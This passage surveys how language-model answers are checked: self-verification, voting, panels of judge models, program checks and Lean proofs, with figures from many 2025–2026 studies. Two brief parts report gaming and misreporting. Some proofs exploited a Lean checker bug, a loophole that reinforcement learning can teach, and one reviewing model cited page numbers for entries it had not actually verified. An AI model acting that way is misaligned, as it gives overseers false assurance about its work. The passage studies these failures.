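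If a check accepts a share *a* of correct answers and a share *b* of wrong ones, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *a*/*b*. With *a* = 95%, this factor is about 2.4 if *b* is 40% and 19 if *b* is 5%. A check adds information whenever *a* is greater than *b*, but one that accepts 95% of all answers, right or wrong, has a factor of 1 and adds none. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves a related result, that self-checking improves accuracy as long as the checking errors stay within certain limits, even if the checker is not strong.

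Passing a second check multiplies the odds of a correct answer again only if the two checks make independent mistakes. With π = 70% and b = 40%, passing two independent checks raises the chance of a correct answer to 93%. If the second check wrongly accepts exactly the same answers as the first, the chance stays at 85%.

### A model's own wrong answers

The false acceptance rate also depends on the source of the error. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with six small open models. Each model answered questions from five collections of medical images, then judged its own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The paper's averages imply that they also accepted roughly 84% of their correct ones, so a pass raised the chance that an answer was right only from about 41% to 45%.

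To test whether models accept their own errors simply because they accept most answers, the researchers had each model judge the wrong answers of all six without information about which model had written them. Their statistical analysis adjusted for differences in how readily the models accept answers and how convincing their errors are in general. Every model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. If a model accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, these factors would mean that it accepts 78% to 93% of its own.

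One possible cause is that models treat text differently when it appears as their own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's earlier reply. Across 14 models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower in relative terms when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. Tsui attributes the gap to training examples in which writers rarely correct themselves.

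This cannot explain the result of Jin and colleagues, whose models judged every answer in a new conversation and did not know who had written it. A more likely cause is that the model lacks the same knowledge when it judges an answer as when it wrote it. When the researchers hid a wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. Tsui's results also suggest that the label showing who wrote the text is a small part of the problem, since models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own real errors even when these were presented as a user's. Starting a new conversation can therefore remove the effect of the label, but not the weakness that caused the error.

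Jin and colleagues also used the models' verdicts as feedback over five rounds of revision. Depending on the collection, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

The researchers' remedy, MirageCheck, has the model check a specific visible detail instead of judging in general whether its answer is right. The model solves the problem again without seeing its first answer, then identifies a detail that would distinguish the two answers, such as which side of the body a finding is on. It examines the image for that detail with both answers hidden and decides which answer the observation supports. This reduced false acceptance to 39.5%, but the check now accepted only about 62% of correct answers. By the formula, an answer that passes then has about a 52% chance of being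 right. In the five-round test, MirageCheck kept accuracy from falling but did not raise it.

Small models read medical images poorly, so the 71% figure should not be applied to frontier models or to written reasoning. In a comparison across five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. The preference for a model's own errors appeared in all six models, so it is more likely than the 71% figure to hold elsewhere, though its size may differ. Testing a checker on another model's mistakes may therefore overestimate how well it catches its own.

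### Checking only the most prominent condition

A checker can also miss an error because of where it is in a claim. Suppose the clinic's report says, "The freezers will use 26,280 kilowatt-hours a year, more than the room used last year." The figure is right, but last year's meter reading was 27,000, so the comparison is wrong. A checker that confirms the figure and stops will accept the sentence. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) call this salient-constraint checking in *When Verification Fails*.

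Ordinary tests of fact-checking rarely reveal this shortcut, because their false claims usually contain an error in the most prominent part, such as a changed number. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote false claims whose most prominent part was true. A model had to combine several pieces of evidence to find the error. The researchers wrote about 200 such claims each for clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts.

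All eight commercial models rejected fewer false claims when the errors were less prominent. The drop in the rejection rate ranged from 2.0 percentage points for GPT-5.4 on tables to 26.7 for Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts. Gemini accepted 12.7% of chart claims with ordinary errors and 39.4% of those with less prominent errors. It also accepted 75.6% of true chart claims. If 70% of claims were true, 93% of the claims it accepted would be true when the false ones had ordinary errors, but 82% when the errors were less prominent.

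The models often had the facts but did not combine them. Listing the relevant facts separately did not consistently help, but explaining how they were related did. The researchers also told Gemini to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part, and in one version to list the parts first. It then rejected more false claims, but also more true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already this strict. On charts, it accepted 16.9% of the harder false claims and 52.6% of the true ones. In the same example, a claim it accepted would have an 88% chance of being true, but it would reject nearly half of the true claims.

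The models judged claims that another model had helped write. A model checking its own report could have the same weakness and also be more likely to accept its own errors.

### How reasoning models recover from planted errors

Natural errors are hard to study because researchers must find them first, so many experiments use planted errors instead. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into chains of thought and let the models continue. They tested three versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the smaller Qwen3-4B.

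On GSM8K, the R1 models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55% to 78% of cases, their chain of thought ended with a wrong result, but their final answer was correct. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error much more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on a harder set.

Hidden recovery might occur because the models memorised the answers, or because they ignored the chain and solved the problem again at the end. Phan and colleagues tested the first explanation with new problems and the second by hiding the original question, so that the model had only the faulty chain to work from. Hidden recovery occurred in both tests. They then compared the models' internal activity during these recoveries with their activity in ordinary correct runs, and called the direction of the average difference a critique vector. Strengthening the activity along this vector made the models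 better at finding mistakes, and weakening it made them worse. This suggests that the models have some internal ability to detect errors that does not appear in the written chain.

The models rarely recovered from their own errors, however. R1-8B's thinking reached a wrong result on 17.5% of the unaltered GSM8K problems, but its final answer was still correct in about one in nine of those cases. The other models recovered on fewer than 1% of all problems. A planted error is usually in a problem the model can otherwise solve, while its own errors are more likely where it lacks the knowledge or skill to find them. Tests with planted errors can therefore make self-correction look much better than it is in ordinary use.

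### Correcting errors during reasoning

If noticing errors is the main difficulty, a program can detect them and leave the model to fix them. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, connected three open models to an algebra program that checks equations while the model is still writing. It calculates both sides of each equation, trying several values for any unknowns. If the sides differ, the software deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step and adds a short message beginning with "Wait" that gives the two conflicting values. The model continues from there. The message does not contain the correct step, and the software intervenes at most three times per problem.

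When a program told models where it had found errors in their work, accuracy on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The models wrote only 6–7% more tokens. All of the measurable gain came from answers in which the program found an error, where accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points. Models therefore often fail to reach the right answer even when told where an error is, although some of those answers may have contained other errors that the program could not detect.

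The method mostly helps models avoid slips on problems they can already solve. The researchers ran each problem five times, grouped problems by the number of successes in four of the runs, and measured the gain on the fifth. For Qwen3-30B, problems solved in one to three of the four runs improved by 8.4 to 8.8 percentage points and accounted for about 82% of the total gain. Problems solved in all four runs or in none changed much less.

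The program also checks each equation separately, without reference to the question, so it can catch an arithmetic error but not a misread input.

### Gemini and 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a public website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent based on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia checks its solutions in ordinary mathematical language, and 212 of them passed. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that human mathematicians then graded these solutions, setting aside 12 as ambiguous and reaching a verdict on the other 200.

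| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the question Erdős intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the solutions that passed the model's own check, 31.5% were correct, counting every technically correct one. The share of wrong solutions that the check accepted is unknown, because the mathematicians graded only solutions that passed. But if Aletheia proposed one solution per problem and its check rejected no correct ones, the check accepted about 22% of the wrong ones. Under those assumptions, most of the solutions that passed were wrong because only about 9% of all the solutions were correct. If 70% had been correct, a check with the same error rates would have passed a set of solutions that was more than 90% correct.

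The 50 correct but irrelevant solutions resulted from specification errors. In some cases the website or Erdős's own paper had misstated the problem. More often, Aletheia used a different valid meaning of a technical term, because no one had given it the site's definitions.

Of the 13 remaining solutions, eight were already in the literature, and Feng and colleagues considered none of the other five worth a research paper by itself. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proving open problems, since the count includes solutions from the literature and some of the problems were not really open.

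Later systems have solved much harder problems, but they have mostly relied on a formal proof checker rather than the model's own judgment. OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open problems in August 2026, and according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), all ten results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. These results therefore do not show how much better models have become at judging their own written proofs.

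Formal checking does not ensure that a problem is stated as intended. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier agent that resolved nine of the 353 formal statements of Erdős problems it worked on, but these nine results unambiguously settled only four problems. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that a human reviewer found no misstatements among the 44 conjectures about number sequences that an AI system had resolved.

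Adamczewski and Bloom then tested five models on 68 conjectures that Bloom had chosen as especially interesting and difficult. With one attempt and $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other models none. Astra's other 66 attempts used up the $300 without producing a proof that the checker accepted. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought its total to five.

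## Voting, repeated runs and review by a second model

A model that checks its own answer often repeats the mistake that produced it. A user can instead run the model several times and take the most common answer, or have a different model review the work. Both methods add information only if the other model or the extra runs tend to make different mistakes.

### What a vote assumes

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, software runs one model several times and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. The method relies on correct runs reaching the same answer and wrong runs reaching different ones. In the clinic's estimate, one run might multiply wrongly and another might drop the maintenance charge. Those two runs would reach different totals, while every correct run would reach $7,101.60.

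Suppose the model is right in 40% of runs and the runs are independent. If no two wrong runs ever agree, the correct total wins a vote of five whenever it appears at least twice, which happens 66% of the time. But if every wrong run converts 3,000 watts to 30 kilowatts and gets a total of $59,136, the correct total needs three of the five votes and wins only 32% of the time, less often than a single run is right.

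### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They requested each move separately from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each request contained the rule for choosing a move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to reply with the next move and the resulting position, and the software put both into the next request.

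The software discarded any reply that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format. In the researchers' tests, roughly 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. An earlier version tried to repair badly formatted replies, but these often came from confused reasoning, so asking again was safer.

For each move, the software kept requesting replies until one answer had k more votes than any other. To calculate how well this works, the researchers assumed that each vote is correct with probability p, that votes are independent, and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Any sequence of votes that puts the correct answer ahead by k has a mirror image that puts the wrong answer ahead by k. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, so these are the odds that the vote picks the correct move. The chance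 of getting all s moves right is therefore:

P(no errors) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With p = 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds by 99.

| Required lead k | Odds that a vote picks the correct move | Expected wrong moves in 1,048,575 | Chance of no wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 99 to 1 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 107 | Practically zero |
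| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | About 96 million to 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

A lead of four takes about 4.1 votes per move on average, so it needs only about four times as many model calls as a single attempt. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The actual run used a lead of three (k = 3) and made no errors. This was less lucky than it looks from the table, because the model's error rate was nearer 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100, and at that rate the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success.

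Voting is this cheap only if it happens at every step. If each request covered 1,000 moves, with 99% accuracy on each move, two replies would rarely agree on every move, and by the researchers' formula the cost would be about 23,000 times as high.

The formula also assumes that every step is about equally hard. Suppose the model got one move right only 60% of the time. With k = 3, the vote on that move would go wrong 23% of the time, however accurate the model was on the other million moves. If the model got the move right less than half the time and its wrong replies were the same, requiring a larger lead would make failure more likely.

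Meyerson and colleagues found some evidence that the model tends to repeat errors on particular steps. In the full run, when they counted long and badly formatted replies, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence predicts. Discarding those replies reduced the number of these moves. When they ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times, which rules out a strong general tendency to repeat errors.

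One move took 18 votes to decide. In the wrong replies that the paper reproduces, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. These replies contained the same illegal move but gave different positions after it, so the software counted them as different answers. If the positions had also matched, the software would have counted the replies as the same answer, and the shared mistake would have been more dangerous.

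### Why the method suits this puzzle

The researchers gave the model a two-sentence rule that determines every move in the Towers of Hanoi, so it never had to plan. The position of the disks provides all the information needed for the next step. Each step has one correct reply, and software can check whether replies match exactly. A short program can also produce the correct moves, so the researchers could measure the model's error rate before choosing k.

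An open-ended analysis lacks most of these features. Ten runs on whether the clinic should replace its freezers may divide the work differently, use different data and word their conclusions differently. Someone must judge which conclusions match before counting votes. Some steps, such as choosing how long a freezer is likely to last, have no single correct answer. The runs may also share a specification error. If the clinic wanted the purchase price included but did not say so, ten votes for $7,101.60 would all be wrong.

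Meyerson and colleagues limit their result to carrying out a known plan. In a small extension, they had agents vote on how to split a multiplication problem into parts, as well as on the answers to those parts. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. A multiplication problem has only one correct answer, so this does not show that voting would work for an analysis that depends on judgment.

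### When wrong answers agree

Reasoning models are more accurate, but their wrong answers also agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from runs of the same problem are identical. If n runs are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is:

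C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose five of eight runs of the clinic's estimate are wrong. Three of the wrong runs give $59,136, and the other two each give a different total. The index is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. It would be 0 if all five wrong totals differed and 1 if they were all the same.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off, which leaves their parameters unchanged. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one would confound that effect, since the two usually differ in training and size as well. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are sets of mathematics problems with open answers, while GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests.

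| Problems | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 1,024 tries. But the comparisons are not fully independent, because they share models and problems, and many of the individual differences are uncertain.

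Reasoning might raise the index because it leaves only the hardest problems unsolved, and these may have one especially tempting wrong answer. To test this, Althoubi kept only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. This left too few problems in one of the ten comparisons, but the index was still higher with reasoning in the other nine. The typical difference fell only slightly, from 0.133 to 0.124.

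### Why voting still worked about as well

On MATH-500, going from one run to a vote of eight removed about a quarter of the errors, both for four reasoning models and for four models without reasoning. Accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models, compared with 3.5 for the others, because the reasoning models had fewer errors to remove. Concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but these results don't show that effect.

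Reasoning has two effects on voting that roughly cancel. When most runs are wrong, a vote can choose the correct answer only if the wrong runs disagree, and reasoning makes them agree more. But reasoning also makes problems where most runs are wrong rarer. In the Qwen3 comparisons, the average share of problems with fewer than half the runs correct fell from 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it. Among problems where only a minority of runs were correct, the vote chose the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. That difference fits this explanation but could be due to chance.

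Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident, using signals such as the probability the model assigned to its answer, the length of its reasoning and its own rating of the answer. The tests covered eight models and five sets of problems. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and problem set was significantly better than plain voting after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

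The weighted and plain votes had the same result in 98.5% of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. High confidence can also be a sign of error. In Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the answer was a sign of a correct answer with reasoning off, but of a wrong answer with reasoning on. The chain of thought may already have committed the model to an answer before the model writes it, so the probability may show how firmly the chain reached its conclusion rather than whether the conclusion is true.

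The result covers open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and votes among eight runs. It does not rule out other uses of confidence, such as discarding some runs before the vote.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Language models often make the same errors, so using models from different companies may add less variety than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

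Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. More worryingly, accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers and similar designs. Choosing the best model from each company may therefore give less variety than it seems to.

Correlated errors (errors that models tend to make on the same items) reduce the value of a panel, and a standard formula estimates by how much. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average error rate is as uncertain as that of this many independent judges:

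n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten judges count as ten independent judges if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but as only 1.8 if ρ = 0.5. At that correlation, adding more judges cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, or two.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8%. In a simulation, independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94%.

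When all nine models agreed, which happened on 319 items, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would be right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the simulation's. But Kohli chose to include many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings that most of the 100 people did not choose.

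More recent and accurate models are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to a request. Each was right 91–93% of the time on 400 pairs, but their average error correlation was 0.56, which makes the three worth 1.4 independent judges. Two models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 5% of items instead of 0.6%. The three models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, while three independent judges with 92% accuracy would reach 98%.

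Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the reference answers, because a wrong reference answer makes every correct judge look wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding such mistakes barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, which were wrong more than a third of the time. The effect could be much larger for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time, since a few bad reference answers would make up a large share of their apparent errors.

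Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. This was below the 93.3% of the three best models, so greater independence did not make up for the small models' lower accuracy.

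Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. These correlations partly reflect events that nobody could have predicted with certainty. If two good forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, both are wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

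### What a second check adds

In the earlier example, a check passed 665 of 700 correct answers and 120 of 300 wrong ones. The table shows what happens when those 785 answers go through a second check.

| Second check | Correct answers that pass both | Wrong answers that pass both | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 665 | 120 | 85% |
| Accepts 95% of correct and 40% of wrong answers, independently of the first | 632 | 48 | 93% |
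| Same overall rates, but its decisions have a correlation of 0.56 with those of the first | 650 | 88 | 88% |
| Accepts 99% of the correct and 90% of the wrong answers that passed the first | 658 | 108 | 86% |

The third row uses the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found among three leading models, applied separately to correct and wrong answers. The row is only an illustration, because they measured errors in choosing between two responses, and decisions to accept or reject an answer may be more or less correlated.

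All the second checks in the table could look equally good when tested alone. Suppose two checkers each accept 120 of the 300 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 40%. If their mistakes are independent, about 48 wrong answers will pass both checkers. If they share a weakness, 108 may pass both. To find out how much a second checker adds, a tester has to run both on the same answers and count the wrong ones that pass both.

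### Choosing a second model

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems to see which models are useful for checking the answers of which others. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that were correct before checking. In the example above, the first check raises the share from 70% to 85%, a gain of 15 percentage points.

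Models gained least from checking their own answers and most when a model from a different family checked them. A checker accepted more wrong answers the more closely its own solutions resembled those it was judging. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors. Checking also helped more in mathematics and logic than on factual questions, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered.

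The strongest reasoning models in the study gained almost nothing from a separate check of their own work. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because the models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of older models' solutions.

Similarity also affects the scores that models give one another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between a judge's scores and the similarity of the judged model's answers to the judge's own. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, which can itself make models similar because accurate models are right on the same questions. Kim and colleagues show how this can happen when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. Any wrong answer the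 judge shares with another model then counts as correct, so weaker models get higher marks than they deserve, especially those from the judge's own developer.

### Reviews of longer documents

People who want a second opinion on an analysis usually give the reviewing model a whole document or table and leave it to find any errors. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025, *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*) tried this during a review of research on health and urban planning. A person had copied details from the source documents into a table, and in autumn 2024 the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the entries for ten sources with the originals. They then planted errors in the table and asked again, this time telling the model to compare carefully.

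The model found 2 of the 39 planted errors. It confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed both the two swapped columns and the entries moved to the wrong sources. It flagged one of four unrelated sentences as out of place. For many of the wrong entries, it cited page numbers where the information supposedly appeared, which could easily persuade a reader that it had checked them.

Even if it never rejected a correct entry, a reviewer that accepts 37 of 39 errors would raise the share of correct answers in the earlier example only from 84.7% to 85.4%. A person had made the table, so the model's preference for its own errors cannot explain the result. But the test was small and used a model that is now two years old. The researchers also gave the model five documents in each request, which may have made careful comparison harder.

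*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) describes a larger test with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean and planted five errors in each. Song compared reviews by Claude, working in a new conversation, with reviews by other models. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two separate Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%).

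The mixed pair found 85 errors but still missed 65. If the two models' misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96. On average, less than a third of the models' findings matched a planted error. Some of the rest may have been real errors that nobody had planted, but a reader would have to check each one to find out.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. The main comparison used one of three sets of reviews, and across all three, mixed pairs found 45–57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30–43%. A program decided whether each finding matched a planted error, partly by looking for shared words. The error descriptions were in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Song also had no raw output to check the Claude reviews against.

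GPT-5.4 may also have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. On the 29 pieces for which Song had complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, and one review by each model found 82. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

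## Checking by program, test and formal proof

Two language models can overlook the same mistake because they learned from similar text. A program that multiplies numbers or compares a step with the rules of logic works differently, so it rarely makes the same mistakes as a model. If such a program checks every step, errors need not accumulate. The program rejects a wrong step, the model tries again, and only steps that pass become part of the chain.

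### Retrying until a step passes

Suppose a model gets a step right with probability p and its tries are independent. All m tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of success is:

P(at least one success in m tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If the check never makes a mistake and each step gets up to m independent tries, each correct with probability p, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability [1 − (1 − p)ᵐ]ⁿ. With p = 0.9, the value used in the table, a single try fails one time in 10, and five tries in a row all fail one time in 100,000.

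| Steps | Success without a check | Tries allowed per step for 99% success | Average tries in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003% | 4 | 111 |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 5 | 1,111 |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 8 | 1.1 million |

A chain ten times as long needs a limit of one more try per step, and the average stays at 1.1. A longer chain therefore takes more computation but doesn't make a wrong answer more likely. If a step uses up its tries, the user gets no answer rather than a wrong one.

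Retries do not help with a step the model cannot do at all. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics, but the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, according to *Open No More* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity.

Retrying does not remove wrong steps that pass the check, so a long chain of reasoning still needs a check that almost never accepts a wrong step.

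### Running code and testing it

The simplest mechanical check is to have the model write a program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. This removes arithmetic slips, but the computer carries out whatever formula the model writes. If the clinic's program divides watts by 100 to get kilowatts, it runs normally and returns the same wrong total, $59,136. Similarly, the programmed checks of Gull and colleagues found slips in engineering calculations but none of the 60 misstated rules.

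Tests can catch some wrong formulas by running the program on inputs with known answers. Testing that 1,000 watts comes out as 1 kilowatt would expose the clinic's mistake, but testing 0 watts would not. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, a set of 100 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. Someone also has to supply the right answers, and a model that gets the conversion wrong may write the same mistake into both the program and the test.

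### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant such as Lean can cover every case at once, because it checks the reasoning rather than individual examples. The user writes a theorem in Lean's formal language, and the theorem becomes the first goal. *ProofBridge* (2025) describes how commands then change the goals step by step until none remain.

For example, suppose a model has to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It can first rewrite the expression as (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepts this step because the two expressions are equal, but would reject (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model then has to show that neither factor is negative. The first is a square, and the second is at least 0 because x is at least −1. Lean turns these steps into a proof that spells out every inference, and a small program called the kernel checks it, so the user has to trust the kernel but not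 the model.

This strictness catches cases that people skip. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a well-known proof about randomised algorithms that needs nᵏ/2ⁿ to be less than 1. For k = 3, this is false when n is between 2 and 9, so a Lean proof has to treat short inputs separately. The strictness also makes formalising a proof laborious. Fortnow had left a later step of the same proof out of an earlier written version because it was so obvious, but that step is very complicated to formalise.

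Lean can have bugs too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows a bogus proof that appeared as checked in Lean 4.33.1. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

Models can exploit such bugs in a proof checker without anyone intending it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an older bug in Lean that let a command report success although the kernel had not checked the theorem in the ordinary way. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for whatever the checker accepts, so it can teach the model to use a loophole. The paper recommends using patched versions of Lean, listing the axioms each proof uses, and checking proofs strictly during training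 as well as afterwards.

### Machine-checked results from 2026

In August 2026 Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely autonomously. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof took about eleven days and used only Lean's three standard axioms, with no unproved placeholders. The proof is 13 million lines long. Under the independent-error model, a writer with no checks would need to average less than one error per 19 million lines to have an even chance of writing a proof of that length without a mistake.

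The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October shows that the method also works for new mathematics. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three variables. Under the hypothesis, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ time for n variables. OpenAI's AI-written paper gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent proportional to n log log n/√(log n), apart from a smaller factor. This exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so the hypothesis is false.

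OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result and that the weaker bound is still subexponential. Anthropic published its own refutation, also with a Lean proof, in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

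The theorem is not a practical advance. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm searches every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. The result also doesn't settle P versus NP, the broader question about such problems, which Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) now ranks as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

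OpenAI's other major result concerns the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest power of n that describes how the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows with n. In October OpenAI proved that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and in November it proved that no lower exponent is. Several researchers have re-proved the October result, and Shpilka (2026) wrote it up for human readers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

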